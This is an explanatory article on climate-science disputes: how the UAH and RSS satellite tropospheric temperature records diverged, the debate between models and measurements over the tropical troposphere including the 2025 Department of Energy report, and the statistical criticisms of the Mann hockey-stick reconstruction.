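Here α is the satellite's coefficient. NOAA-9's instrument warmed almost steadily throughout its life, so a wrong α leaves a trend that looks like a change in the climate. UAH's α for NOAA-9 was 0.095 and RSS's was 0.020. They differed because UAH ignored overlaps between satellites shorter than a set minimum when it estimated the coefficients, while RSS used every five-day period in which two satellites were working and gave each equal weight. When RSS applied UAH's rules to its own readings, its α rose to 0.075.

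RSS then used UAH's value of 0.095 in its own calculation and changed nothing else, and the ocean trend fell from 0.098 to 0.022 °C per decade. When UAH used RSS's value with its own data, it found a smaller effect, 0.05 °C per decade. By either estimate, the difference in this one value for one satellite accounted for more than half of the disagreement.

The disagreement over NOAA-9's coefficient was harder to settle than orbital decay had been, because no independent measurement showed the correct value. UAH's value made NOAA-9 agree better with NOAA-6 and worse with the other satellites it overlapped. RSS could argue that its method used more of the evidence, which is a good reason to prefer it but does not prove it correct.

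Balloon data could not settle the disagreement either. The two satellite records agreed well over the high northern latitudes, where most of the good balloon stations were, but differed over the tropics and the southern oceans, which had few. Several balloon studies showed 0.1 to 0.2 °C per decade less warming than RSS, but the trend at a single station could change by more than 0.1 °C per decade depending on how analysts adjusted for equipment changes. Mears and his colleagues argued that satellite records should not be checked against balloons alone and that tests of internal consistency deserved equal weight.

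### The drift correction, 2005

The two groups also handled the daily cycle differently. UAH estimated it from the scan, as described above. RSS used hourly temperatures from a climate model and checked the result against the differences between a satellite's northbound and southbound passes, which are about twelve hours apart. RSS also tried multiplying the correction by a range of factors, and the one that made overlapping satellites agree best was close to 1. Using UAH's correction in RSS's record lowered the global TMT trend by only 0.006 °C per decade.

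The drift correction mattered more for TLT, where the formula triples any difference between the inner and outer views. RSS later built a TLT record, and in 2005 Mears and Wentz found that UAH's drift correction for TLT had the wrong sign, an error that had gone unnoticed since 1998. A correction with the wrong sign doubles the error it should remove.

UAH accepted the finding and issued a corrected record. According to Thorne and colleagues, the global trend changed little, but the corrected record showed more warming in the tropics and less in the middle and high latitudes. The change in the tropics mattered most because the satellite record and the models were furthest apart there. A rival group had found the fault while solving the same problem by another method, after UAH's comparisons with balloons had failed to expose it for seven years.

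### Stratospheric cooling and sunlit balloons

Two other groups worked on faults that had made the troposphere seem to warm too little in more than one record. The first fault was that TMT includes some signal from the stratosphere. In 2004, Fu and three colleagues proposed in *Nature* a method of removing this signal that differed from UAH's. They combined TMT with the MSU channel for the lower stratosphere, using weights that cancel most of the stratospheric signal.

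UAH's own trends for 1979 to 1998 give an idea of how much this could matter. Thorne and colleagues put the stratosphere's share of TMT at 10 to 15%. If the share is 10%, then

0.04 = 0.9 × troposphere + 0.1 × (−0.49)

and the troposphere's trend is about +0.10 °C per decade. With a share of 15% it is +0.13. This is only a rough calculation, because the stratospheric channel is centred higher than the air that leaks into TMT. Still, a trend of 0.04 could conceal tropospheric warming two or three times as large. It also exceeds the +0.06 in UAH's own TLT, which was supposed to be free of the stratosphere, though the error ranges are wide enough to allow for that.

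An early critical analysis raised several problems with Fu's proposal, and UAH objected to the approach. One reason for caution is that any such combination gives some layers of the atmosphere a negative weight, so warming in those layers lowers the result, though the same is true of TLT. When other researchers applied Fu's method to model output, the agreement between measurements and theory improved, and some inconsistencies among UAH's tropospheric products became apparent.

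The second fault was in the balloon records. Sunlight heats a radiosonde's temperature sensor, so daytime readings are too warm unless the instrument's design or a later correction allows for it. If newer instruments are heated less than older ones, daytime temperatures appear to fall over the years even when the air has not cooled. In 2005, Sherwood and colleagues, among others, compared daytime with night-time soundings and found that daytime temperatures had cooled suspiciously relative to night-time ones across the globe, most of all in the tropics. Some of the bias remained even in records that other groups had already adjusted.

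This weakened UAH's main defence of its trend, which was that it agreed with the balloon records. If the balloon records also showed a false cooling, the two agreed partly because both were wrong in the same direction. The balloon records were also not always independent of the satellites. Hegerl and Wallace used a British balloon record whose makers had corrected jumps at some stations using the UAH satellite data, though only where a station's history suggested a change of equipment.

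### The 2006 assessment

By then the US Climate Change Science Program, which coordinated federal climate research, had commissioned a new assessment. Like the 2000 panel, it brought the opposing scientists together, but this time they had several satellite and balloon records to compare. Christy wrote the chapter on the observing systems with Dian Seidel and Sherwood, who had just helped to undermine the balloon evidence. Santer wrote the chapter on reconciling measurements with theory, with Joyce Penner and Thorne. The work took several years and led to many research papers.

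The resulting assessment, *Temperature Trends in the Lower Atmosphere*, appeared in 2006. According to Thorne and colleagues, it found no evidence of a discrepancy between global surface and tropospheric trends. It left the discrepancy in the tropics unresolved but considered measurement errors the most likely explanation. This was a clear change from 2000 and 2001, when the National Research Council and the IPCC had both concluded that the surface was warming significantly faster than the troposphere.

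The trends still differed despite the finding of "no discrepancy". Every current record showed the troposphere warming since 1979, but most showed it warming less than the surface and some more, so it was unclear which had warmed faster. The gap had partly closed, and its error range had widened to include the differences between groups. In its 2007 report, the IPCC found it difficult to defend a judgement about which record, if any, was closest to the truth.

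Christy had signed a report that found no global discrepancy, but he still thought his own record was the best one. Over the next few years he and a colleague compared both satellite records with balloon data from the United States and Australia and concluded that UAH's was more reasonable. They traced the main problem to RSS's handling of the change from NOAA-11 to NOAA-12. Two other teams independently reached similar findings. Thorne and colleagues noted that these comparisons generally used balloon data that probably still contained a false cooling, but also accepted that satellite records are least certain when a satellite is drifting quickly, as NOAA-11 was.

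In 2000, UAH tested its own uncertainty by raising and lowering its instrument coefficients by 0.003 in various combinations, and the TMT trend stayed between +0.033 and +0.043 °C per decade. But RSS's coefficient for NOAA-9 differed from UAH's by 0.075, twenty-five times as much, because RSS had made a different decision about which overlaps to use. UAH's tests and RSS's statistical error range both left out the effect of that decision. Neither group's published range, ±0.06 for UAH and about ±0.03 for RSS, was wide enough to include the other group's trend.

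Looking back over twenty years of the dispute, Thorne and colleagues blame it mainly on how little anyone knew about the uncertainty of the trends. They compare the 1990 record to a single watch, whose owner always thinks he knows the time, and conclude that a single version of a dataset cannot show its structural uncertainty, however respected the group that made it.

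## The tropical troposphere: models against measurements, 2004 to 2026

The 2006 assessment found no discrepancy globally, but one remained in the tropics. Most records there showed the surface warming faster than the air above it, while most model runs showed the air warming faster. Since then, the dispute has mainly been over differences between measurements and climate models. These are harder to explain than differences between two instruments, because an error in either the measurements or the models can produce the same gap.

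### Why tropical air should warm faster than the sea below it

Air rising from the surface expands as the pressure falls, and the expansion cools it by 9.8 °C per kilometre if no water condenses. Over a warm tropical sea, water vapour in the rising air condenses into cloud and rain. The condensation releases heat, so the air cools more slowly. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, about 6% more per degree at tropical temperatures. Air that starts one degree warmer therefore has more vapour to condense and ends up more than one degree warmer at an altitude of 10 km.

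A kilogram of air over the tropical ocean holds about 18 grams of vapour. If it warms by 1 °C and its relative humidity stays the same, it holds about 1.1 grams more. Condensing that extra vapour releases about 2.7 kilojoules, enough to warm the air by a further 2.7 °C. Some of this energy goes into lifting the air higher, because the warmer column beneath it expands. Even so, the upper troposphere should warm more than twice as much as the surface. The thick layer that TLT covers should warm less than that, and Hurrell and Trenberth found a ratio of about 1.3 between its warming and the surface's.

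Thunderstorms cover only a small part of the tropics at any time, but their warmth spreads through the whole belt. This happens because the Earth's rotation has little effect on winds near the equator, so large temperature differences cannot persist there. Researchers call the expected warming maximum at 10 to 12 km the "hot spot".

A brighter Sun or an El Niño would produce a hot spot just as greenhouse gases would, so a missing hot spot would not be evidence about the cause of the warming. If the hot spot is missing, the surface record, the measurements aloft or the theory of convection must be wrong. Stratospheric temperature is better evidence of the cause, because greenhouse gases cool the stratosphere and a brighter Sun would warm it.

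Nobody disputes that convection can warm the troposphere more than the surface over short periods. Spencer (2026), in *UAH v6.1 Global Temperature Update for May, 2026*, reported that UAH's global lower-troposphere temperature rose from 0.39 to 0.53 °C above its 1991–2020 average between April and May, while a surface analysis fell from 0.38 to 0.34. In the tropics, the satellite figure rose from 0.23 to 0.58. Spencer thinks a burst of extra convection, probably in the tropics, moved heat from the surface into the air above. The disagreement is about whether the tropical troposphere has also warmed more than the surface over decades.

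### Douglass against Santer

In 2004 David Douglass, a physicist at the University of Rochester, published papers with Benjamin Pearson and Fred Singer claiming that satellite and balloon data contradicted the models. RealClimate's *Tropical tropospheric trends* (2007) criticized them for trusting the measurements too much and misjudging how uncertain short trends are. In December 2007 the three and Christy published a paper on the tropics in the *International Journal of Climatology*, which concluded that models and observations "disagree to a statistically significant extent". Singer claimed that the result falsified the hypothesis of man-made greenhouse warming, but that does not follow even if the result is right.

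Santer, Thorne and colleagues (2008) replied in the same journal that October with *Consistency of modelled and observed temperature trends in the tropical troposphere*. Mears and Wentz of RSS were among the paper's seventeen authors. Santer's group accused Douglass's group of two statistical errors. Douglass's test ignored the uncertainty that El Niño and similar fluctuations add to the measured trend, and it compared the measurements with the wrong range of model results.

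Douglass and his co-authors had averaged the models' trends and tested whether the measured trend fell within two standard errors of that average. The standard error is the spread of the individual values divided by roughly the square root of their number. It measures how precisely the average is known, not how far a single case, such as the real climate, may lie from it.

Santer and his colleagues illustrated the difference with five runs of one Japanese model. The runs had the same physics and the same outside influences, and differed only in their internal variability. Their tropical TLT trends for 1979 to 1999 were 0.042, 0.348, 0.277, 0.362 and 0.371 °C per decade. The first was low partly because El Niños happened to fall near its beginning and middle and a La Niña at its end. The five trends have an average of 0.280 and a standard deviation of 0.138, so the standard error of the average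 is 0.138/√5, or 0.062.

| Test | Accepted range, °C per decade | Runs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Average ± 2 standard errors | 0.156 to 0.404 | 4 of 5 |
| Average ± 2 standard deviations | 0.004 to 0.556 | 5 of 5 |

By the first test, the model is inconsistent with one of its own runs. More runs make this worse. With a hundred runs and the same spread, the standard error would be 0.014 and the accepted range would be 0.252 to 0.308. Only about one run in six would fall inside that range, so a perfect model would fail the test most of the time.

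The standard error of the average is still useful for asking whether models are biased on average, provided that the test also includes the uncertainty of the measured trend:

d = (average model trend − measured trend) / √(SE² of the average + SE² of the measured trend)

Suppose the measured trend is 0.06, with a standard error of 0.14. Both figures are invented, though the second is about the spread of the five runs. The gap between the measured trend and the model average is 0.22. That is 3.5 times the model average's standard error of 0.062, a clear conflict. When the measurement's uncertainty is included, the combined standard error is 0.153 and the gap is only 1.4 standard errors, which is not a significant difference.

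Santer and his colleagues also used newer data. The balloon records Douglass's group had used showed less warming in the tropical lower troposphere than any of the four newer versions did. RSS's latest satellite record showed the tropical lower troposphere warming faster than the surface did in any of the four surface records Santer's group compared it with. Revised sea-temperature records showed slightly less tropical warming than before, which also narrowed the gap. Even with UAH's data, Santer's group found no serious conflict with the models.

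Critics objected that the overlap merely reflected how noisy the models were and how much they disagreed with each other, and so gave no reason to trust their projections. They had a point, because comparing a measurement with the full spread of model results is a lenient test. Adding a poor model widens the spread and makes every measurement easier to accept. Santer's paper showed that Douglass had not established a contradiction, but it did not show that the models were right.

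### What a longer record did to the argument

Santer's comparison covered only 1979 to 1999 because most of the model runs ended in 1999, although satellite data were available through 2007. A large bias could be indistinguishable from noise in a 21-year record. For the same noise, the standard error of a trend over 46 years is less than a third of that over 21 years.

In 2010 Ross McKitrick, a Canadian economist best known in climate science for his criticism of the hockey stick, repeated the comparison with two co-authors, using data to 2009. They found that the models had warmed significantly faster than the tropical troposphere. He and Christy returned to the question in 2018, and in 2020 they tested the models of CMIP6, the set of runs that modelling centres prepared for the IPCC's 2021 report. From 1979 to 2014, every model warmed faster than the average of the satellite, balloon and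 reanalysis records, in both the lower and the middle troposphere, in the tropics and globally. (A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by feeding many kinds of observation into a forecasting model.) The difference was statistically significant for most individual models and highly significant for the average of the models.

*A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate* (Christy, Curry and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US Department of Energy that McKitrick co-wrote, extended the comparison to 2024 with 35 models. Recent warm years raised the measured trend slightly and widened its error range, but most models still warmed significantly faster than the measurements.

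Researchers who are not sceptics report the same result. In 2021 the IPCC concluded with medium confidence that models overestimate warming in the tropical upper troposphere for 1979 to 2014 by at least 0.1 °C per decade. It judged the models more accurate in the lower troposphere and least accurate at an altitude of about 12 km. Po-Chedley, Christy and colleagues (2023), in the *Tropospheric Temperature* chapter of the annual *State of the Climate* survey, also write that models tend to show more warming than satellite records, particularly in the tropics. Stephen Po-Chedley works at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, as Santer did. His co-authors included Christy of UAH, Mears of RSS and Cheng-Zhi Zou of STAR, whose groups produce competing satellite records.

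So most of the people who argued in 2008 about whether a gap existed now accept one. What they disagree about is its cause.

### The measured trends today

Po-Chedley and his colleagues listed the measured trends to the end of 2022, in °C per decade. The table adds UAH's newer figure and the surface rate Hausfather gives.

| Record | Period | Global lower troposphere | Tropical troposphere |
|---|---|---|---|
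| UAH v6.0 | 1979–2022 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| UAH v6.1 | 1979–May 2026 | 0.16 | – |
| RSS v4.0 | 1979–2022 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| STAR v5.0 | to 2022 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Three balloon records | 1979–2022 | 0.17 to 0.22 | 0.15 to 0.19 |
| Three reanalyses | to 2022 | 0.18 to 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.17 |
| Surface | since the 1970s | about 0.2 | – |

STAR's global figure starts in 1981. UAH and STAR also sample the lower troposphere at slightly different heights from the others, which lowers their trends by about 0.01. UAH's trend is 0.22 over land and 0.13 over the oceans.

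Much of the rise in UAH's trend from 0.13 to 0.16 comes from the very warm years since 2023, although the version also changed. Surface records suggest that warming has sped up. *Significant Increase in Global Warming Rate Since 2015, Even with Natural Variability* (2026), ICCI's summary of a paper in *Geophysical Research Letters*, puts the rate over the past decade at about 0.35 °C per decade after adjustment for El Niño, volcanoes and the Sun, against just under 0.2 before. The evidence from satellites is weaker. A preprint, *Satellite Data Records as a Tool to Monitor Changes in Air Temperature* (2026), claimed a lower-troposphere trend of up to 0.48 °C per decade since 2015, four to five times the earlier rate. A referee said they could not support publication. The preprint appeared to ignore the correlation between successive years, and it tested the best of many candidate dates for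 the change in trend as if that date had been chosen in advance. Both faults make error ranges too narrow.

### Where the gap between models and measurements might come from

The satellite records may understate the warming. RSS and STAR still differ by 0.06 °C per decade in the tropics and 0.08 globally. One source of uncertainty is the change of instrument around the turn of the century. While both were flying, NOAA-14, the last satellite with the old MSU, showed more warming than NOAA-15, the first with its successor, AMSU. A group that relies on NOAA-14 gets a larger long-term trend than one that relies on NOAA-15.

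STAR used to have the largest trend of the three groups in the middle troposphere. For version 5, Zou and his colleagues took the latest instruments as their reference and adjusted the older satellites to match them. They had already published a study of satellites in stable orbits, which largely avoid the drift in measurement time that had caused difficulty for UAH and RSS. The change cut STAR's global tropospheric trend for 1979 to 2021 from 0.23 to 0.14 °C per decade. Gavin Schmidt (2023), in *A NOAA-STAR dataset is born*, called this quite a radical departure from the previous version. The revision moved a government record away from the models, which counts against the suspicion that climate scientists adjust data only towards them. Po-Chedley and his colleagues say that updates commonly change a trend by a few hundredths of a degree per decade, but this one changed it by 0.09 °C per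 decade, which shows how large the structural uncertainty remains.

Satellite measurements of water vapour provide a check on the temperature records that does not use the MSU temperature channels. Other satellite instruments measure the total vapour above the oceans, which rises with temperature because warm air can hold more water. For example, if vapour rises by 1.4% a decade and each degree of warming adds 7%, the lower air should be warming by about 0.2 °C a decade. In *Using Climate Model Simulations to Constrain Observations* (2021), Santer, Mears and others compared the ratios between tropical moistening and warming in models and in measurements. Measured moistening was larger relative to measured warming than the models led them to expect. They concluded that the satellite records either underestimate tropospheric warming or overestimate moistening, but could not say which. The check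 favours the warmer temperature records, but the expected ratio comes from models, so it cannot settle whether the models are right.

Researchers can also estimate temperature from wind, because differences in temperature from place to place make the wind change with height. Weather services measure wind by tracking the balloon, which avoids the problem of sunlight on the temperature sensor. *Warming maximum in the tropical upper troposphere deduced from thermal winds* (*Nature Geoscience*, 2008) used balloon winds since 1970 and found the strongest warming where theory predicts the hot spot. Winds show only temperature differences between places, so the method needs a temperature from another source as a reference point.

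Another explanation is internal variability. Po-Chedley and his colleagues say that slow natural fluctuations have reduced the observed warming since 1979. Tropical sea temperatures have also risen less than in the average model, and moist convection should amplify that shortfall aloft. In earlier work, Po-Chedley examined many runs of a single model. Runs in which the central and eastern Pacific happened to warm little also warmed little aloft, and some of these runs had tropospheric trends within the satellite range. The real Pacific has followed a similar pattern.

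The pattern may not be due to chance, however. Christy, Curry and their co-authors cite papers from 2019 and 2024 arguing that rising greenhouse gases strengthen the contrast between the warm western and cool eastern Pacific, and that the models wrongly show it weakening. If the pattern is a natural fluctuation, it should eventually reverse and the warming aloft should speed up, whereas a response to greenhouse gases should persist. Telling the two apart may take several more decades of measurements.

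The models may also have used inaccurate histories of outside influences, such as smoke from fires. The emissions data for CMIP6 contain a discontinuity in smoke from burning vegetation, and a 2022 study found that this discontinuity had inflated recent warming in one leading American model. Other models used the same data and may have the same fault. This explanation is the easiest to test, because a modelling centre can correct the data and run the model again.

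Some models may also be too sensitive. Climate sensitivity is the eventual surface warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It ranges from 1.8 to 5.7 °C across the CMIP6 models, and several lie above the range the IPCC considers likely. McKitrick and Christy found a larger bias in the more sensitive models, which supports this explanation, but the less sensitive models also warmed too much, so high sensitivity cannot explain the whole gap. A missing cloud process could also contribute. When researchers added to one model a hypothetical change in tropical clouds that offsets some of the warming, half of its bias in the upper troposphere disappeared.

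The IPCC found it difficult to separate the effect of the models' sensitivity from the effects of aerosols and natural variability. Po-Chedley and his colleagues think the models probably warm too much both because they are given the wrong influences on climate and because they are too sensitive. They also think that natural variability has added to the gap between models and measurements, and that errors in the measurements are possible. Christy put his name to this list of causes in 2023, but two years later he co-wrote a much more definite account.

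### The Department of Energy report

In late March 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, brought together Christy, Spencer, McKitrick, the climatologist Judith Curry and the physicist Steven Koonin to write about climate science for policymakers. They began in early April and had until 28 May to produce a draft. The department published their report on 29 July, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was proposing to repeal its endangerment finding, the 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare.

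The chapter on models says that they warm too much at almost every level and that the bias, once limited to the tropics, is now global. Much of this rests on McKitrick and Christy's comparisons and is numerically sound. The interpretation is weaker. The five suggest that the models misrepresent "certain fundamental feedback processes", although a few pages earlier they quote the IPCC on aerosols and internal variability. They also say that the 2006 assessment flagged a serious inconsistency, but it called the inconsistency "potentially serious" and considered errors in the measurements more likely than errors in the models.

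Their most striking diagram comes from an online supplement to an earlier IPCC report. It shows measured tropical warming from 1979 to 2010 inside the range of model runs without added carbon dioxide and outside the range of runs with it. The overlap with the runs without added carbon dioxide shows that a small trend over 32 years is hard to tell from zero. It is compatible with carbon dioxide causing some warming, but less than the models simulate. The five accept that carbon dioxide has a warming influence.

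More than 85 scientists published a rebuttal soon afterwards. A separate review, the National Academies' *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025), argued that basic physics leads to the same conclusion about future warming as the models do. This does not remove the tropical gap, but it means the case for continued warming does not depend on the models alone.

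Santer concentrated on another claim in the report, that the stratosphere has warmed since 2000, contrary to the expected fingerprint of greenhouse warming, in which the troposphere warms and the stratosphere cools. In slides for a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lecture series, he showed satellite data with no such warming between 25 and 50 km. The claim applied only to the lower stratosphere, at about 15 to 20 km, where the expected signal is small and the ozone layer has been recovering.

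He published two papers on the subject in 2026 and put the data for the first, *Model simulation output and satellite data for 2026 Santer et al* (2026), in a public archive. According to the abstract of the second, in Skeptical Science's *New Research for Week #36 2026* (2026), the department's report gave no references or data for its claim, which seemed to rest on an unpublished figure. Koonin had shown such a figure in a talk at the University of Texas at Austin. According to RealClimate's *Koonin's Temperature of the LOL Stratosphere* (2026), the measured trends in Koonin's figure averaged about 0.27 °C per decade for the tropical lower stratosphere, while the correct trends are within 0.1 °C per decade of zero and agree with the models. Christy confirmed that the data in the figure were wrong, in a statement recorded in the paper's acknowledgements.

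That settled the dispute over the graph, and the person who confirmed the error belonged to the group that had relied on the claim. Santer's charge about references is too strong, however. The report cites a 2018 study of 60 balloon stations, co-authored by Mears, that found warming between 15 and 30 km since the turn of the century. But the report also quotes the IPCC's finding that most datasets show no significant trend in the lower stratosphere from 2000 to 2019, which does not support a general statement that the stratosphere has warmed.

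Two advocacy organisations, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued over how the group had worked. They sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires committees that advise the government to work in public and have balanced membership. The department disbanded the group, hoping to avoid legal scrutiny, according to an article excerpted in SEJ's *Judge Rules Department Of Energy's Climate Working Group Was Illegal*. In September 2025 Judge William Young rejected the argument that the group's five members had met only to exchange facts or information. The Justice Department later stopped contesting the violation, and the judge ordered the release of the group's records, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*.

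On 30 January 2026 he declared that the department had broken the law. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes the judgment and several released emails, including one in which a political appointee told the members that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the endangerment determination.

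McKitrick replied in a 2026 post, *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report*, that the five had demanded and received full editorial independence, and that nobody had ordered them to attack the endangerment finding. The released emails do not show officials dictating conclusions, but they make it hard to accept his statement that the group was "kept well away" from the EPA's work, since according to one email, a member had suggested closer coordination with the agency's lawyers. McKitrick also argued that the plan to publish comments and responses made the process more open than the IPCC's, whose drafts are confidential.

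The EPA had cited the report 22 times in its proposal. According to McKitrick, the final repeal was based on limits to the agency's legal authority, and the EPA states in a footnote that it did not rely on the report. He says court conditions prevent the five from responding to public comments as a group or issuing a revised version, although they are answering critics individually. On the day of the January ruling, the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the report was still available on government websites. The Department of Energy's *Climate* page presents the report's main findings.

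## The hockey stick: how it was made and what its critics found

The hockey stick is a graph of Northern Hemisphere temperature over the past thousand years, and the best-known attempt to find out from proxies whether recent warmth is unusual. Temperature drifts downwards for most of the millennium (the shaft) and rises steeply in the twentieth century (the blade). The dispute over the graph began when two outsiders said that the method of calculation had produced its shape, and that a corrected version would make the early fifteenth century as warm as the twentieth.

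### From tree rings to a hemispheric average

Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes combined tree rings, ice cores, corals and a few long thermometer and rainfall records in *Global-scale temperature patterns and climate forcing over the past six centuries* (1998). About 90% of their 415 records were tree-ring series, many from North America. If they had used every series separately, North America could have dominated the result.

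They therefore condensed each dense network of tree-ring sites into a few principal components, which are weighted sums of many series. The method sets the weights of the first component (PC1) so that the sum varies as much as possible, then sets those of the second to capture as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. This reduced the 415 records to 112 indicators for the years since 1820. Only 22 indicators reached back to 1400.

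They also used principal components on the thermometer data, from 1,082 places on a global grid, to find the main patterns of temperature variation since 1902. The first pattern, a general warming, accounted for 73% of the variation in the Northern Hemisphere average. To calibrate the indicators, they worked out how strongly each one had responded to each pattern from 1902 to 1980. For every earlier year they then reversed the calculation, finding the pattern strengths that best fitted all the indicators together, and calculated the hemispheric average from those strengths. Earlier periods had fewer indicators, so they could recover fewer patterns, from eleven after 1780 down to one for 1400 to 1449.

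To check the result, they had withheld the thermometer readings for 1854 to 1901. They scored the reconstruction on those years with a statistic that most of the later literature calls RE, for reduction of error:

RE = 1 − Σ(y − x)² / Σy²

Here y is the measured temperature and x the reconstructed one, both relative to the 1902–1980 average. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the 1902–1980 average every year scores 0. The step that reached back to 1400 scored 0.51.

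The 1998 paper concluded with about 99.7% certainty that 1990, 1995 and 1997 had each been warmer than any other year since 1400. It made a separate argument about the cause by correlating the curve with carbon dioxide, the Sun's output and volcanic dust in a moving 200-year window. Carbon dioxide became the strongest influence only when the window reached into the twentieth century.

### The extension to the year 1000

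A year later, Mann, Bradley and Hughes extended the curve back to the year 1000 in *Northern Hemisphere Temperatures During the Past Millennium* (1999), using only twelve indicators. Three of these were principal components of 28 North American tree-ring series. They found that without the first component, the reconstruction had no skill in either the calibration years or the years withheld for testing.

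PC1 also needed a correction because trees at some of the highest sites in the western United States had grown faster than local warming could explain. Extra carbon dioxide in the air may have fertilised them. The team compared PC1 with tree rings from the northern edge of the Canadian and Alaskan forests. The two records moved together from 1400 to 1800 and then diverged, so the team treated the slowly changing part of the difference as non-climatic and removed it from PC1.

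On the resulting curve, the decade 1989–1998 was 0.45 °C above the 1902–1980 average, while the warmest decade before the twentieth century, 1166–1175, was 0.11 °C above it. The year 1998 was 0.78 °C above the average, and the warmest year before the twentieth century, 1249, was 0.27 °C above it. The paper called the 1990s "likely" the warmest decade and 1998 the warmest year of the millennium. The figures for 1989–1998 came from thermometers, because the reconstruction stops in 1980, when many of the proxy series end.

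The paper acknowledged its weaknesses fairly openly. Its full title ends with "Inferences, Uncertainties, and Limitations", and it warned that its error ranges were too wide for firm conclusions about the centuries before 1400. Its temperature estimates for the eleventh and twelfth centuries were within one standard error of the twentieth-century average.

Those cautions received less attention than the graph. The IPCC's 2001 report printed the curve in its summary for policymakers and adopted the judgement about the 1990s and 1998 as "likely". Mann and John Christy were two of the ten people who wrote the chapter on observed climate. According to the National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006), many people took the graph as definitive evidence that humans had caused the recent warming. A temperature curve alone cannot establish the cause,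 because it shows only when and how much the temperature changed.

### Short centring

Stephen McIntyre worked for an exploration company in Toronto. He and Ross McKitrick, the economist who later compared climate models with satellite records, published their main criticism in a climate journal paper, *Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance* (McIntyre and McKitrick, 2005). They first objected to how Mann's program prepared the data before calculating the principal components. An analyst normally subtracts from each series its average over the whole period, here 1400 to 1980, but Mann's program subtracted the average for 1902 to 1980 only. Critics came to call this short centring. The reason was probably convenience, because the records start in different years but nearly all of them cover 1902 to 1980.

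Two invented series over ten periods illustrate the effect. The last two periods are the calibration period. "Wiggle" alternates between +1 and −1 throughout. "Bend" is 0 for eight periods and 2 for the last two. The method measures the variation in a series by centring it and summing the squares.

| Series | Average of all ten periods | Sum of squares, full centring | Average of last two periods | Sum of squares, short centring |
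|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiggle | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Bend | 0.4 | 6.4 | 2 | 32 |

The two series are uncorrelated, so PC1 is whichever has the larger sum of squares. That is Wiggle with full centring but Bend with short centring, which puts each of Bend's eight flat periods 2 away from the baseline. Moving the baseline away from a series' true average increases its sum of squares by the number of periods times the square of the distance moved, which for Bend is 10 × 1.6², or 25.6.

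A series that bent down to −2 would gain just as much. Short centring also gives every bent series a long run of values on one side of zero, so bent series resemble one another even when they are unrelated, and the method combines them.

McIntyre and McKitrick tested this with random numbers. They took the 70 North American tree-ring series that reach back to 1400 and measured their persistence, the tendency of one year's value to resemble those before it. They generated 70 random series of 581 years with the same persistence and no trend, applied the short centring, and extracted PC1. They did this 10,000 times. They scored the shape of each PC1 by subtracting its 1400–1980 average from its 1902–1980 average and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole series. A score of at least 1, in either direction, counted as a hockey stick. With short centring, more than 99% of the runs produced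 one, compared with 15.3% with full centring.

About half of these hockey sticks were upside down, but this does not affect the later steps because calibration gives those series a negative weight.

The simulation established the bias, and Huybers (2005), in *Comment on “Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance”*, confirmed it with a separate program. But the simulation did not show that the real PC1 was noise. With short centring, the simulated PC1 typically accounted for 13% of the variation in the network, and it exceeded 23% in only one run in a hundred. The real PC1 accounted for 38%, so the trees did share a common pattern. The next objection concerned what that pattern represented.

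### Bristlecone pines

Short centring gave the most weight to the series with the strongest twentieth-century bend. Fifteen high-altitude sites of bristlecone pine and the closely related foxtail pine accounted for 93% of the variance in PC1. The most heavily weighted site, Sheep Mountain in California, had over 390 times the weight of the least weighted. The pines at these fifteen sites were largely the trees suspected of responding to carbon dioxide. The 1999 paper had corrected for this possible effect, but the 1998 paper had not.

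When McIntyre and McKitrick centred the data on the whole period, PC1 had no hockey-stick shape, and the bristlecone pattern appeared only in the fourth component, which accounted for less than 8% of the variation. They concluded that nobody could fairly call it the dominant pattern of North American tree growth.

Huybers, an oceanographer at Woods Hole in Massachusetts, thought McIntyre and McKitrick had overcorrected. They had centred the series properly but had not scaled them to equal variance, so trees whose growth naturally varied more had more weight. He compared the variance of each tree-ring series with that of the nearest thermometer record and found no meaningful relationship, which suggested that the differences came from species and site rather than climate. He proposed centring each series on the whole period and scaling it to equal variance.

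| Treatment of the 70 series | Hockey-stick score of PC1 | Share of variation in PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mann, Bradley and Hughes: short centring | 1.6 | 38% |
| McIntyre and McKitrick: full centring, no scaling | 0.3 | 19% |
| Huybers: full centring and scaling | 0.8 | 17% |

His version falls between the other two. He also pointed out that a simple average of the 70 series was nearly the same under all three treatments, and suggested using simple averages in future.

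### The verification scores

McIntyre and McKitrick's third objection was that the 1400 step had failed its test. The 1998 paper reported RE but no other verification statistic for that step. They rebuilt the step and got an RE of 0.46, close to the published 0.51. But R², the squared correlation between reconstructed and measured temperatures, was only 0.02, and the coefficient of efficiency (CE) was −0.26. CE uses the same formula as RE, except that the denominator measures departures from the average of the withheld years.

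A reconstruction can pass the RE test and fail the R² and CE tests. Suppose, in a made-up four-year example, that the measured values were −0.3, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.1 °C, and the reconstruction gave −0.25, −0.25, −0.15 and −0.15. The reconstruction has the right average, −0.2, but its ups and downs are uncorrelated with the measured ones, so R² is zero. The squared errors add up to 0.05 and the squared measured values to 0.20, so RE is 1 − 0.05/0.20 = 0.75. CE uses the squared differences from the measured average instead, which add up to only 0.04, so it is 1 − 0.05/0.04 = −0.25.

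So the 1400 step correctly showed that the late nineteenth century was colder than the twentieth, but it did not track individual years. Wahl and Ammann (2007), in *Robustness of the Mann, Bradley, Hughes reconstruction of Northern Hemisphere surface temperatures*, defended the use of RE by saying that the argument was about the average of several decades in the fifteenth century, which does not require accuracy in single years. This is a reasonable reply, but a single difference between two averages is a weak test, and any series that rises in the twentieth century, for whatever reason, has a good chance of passing it.

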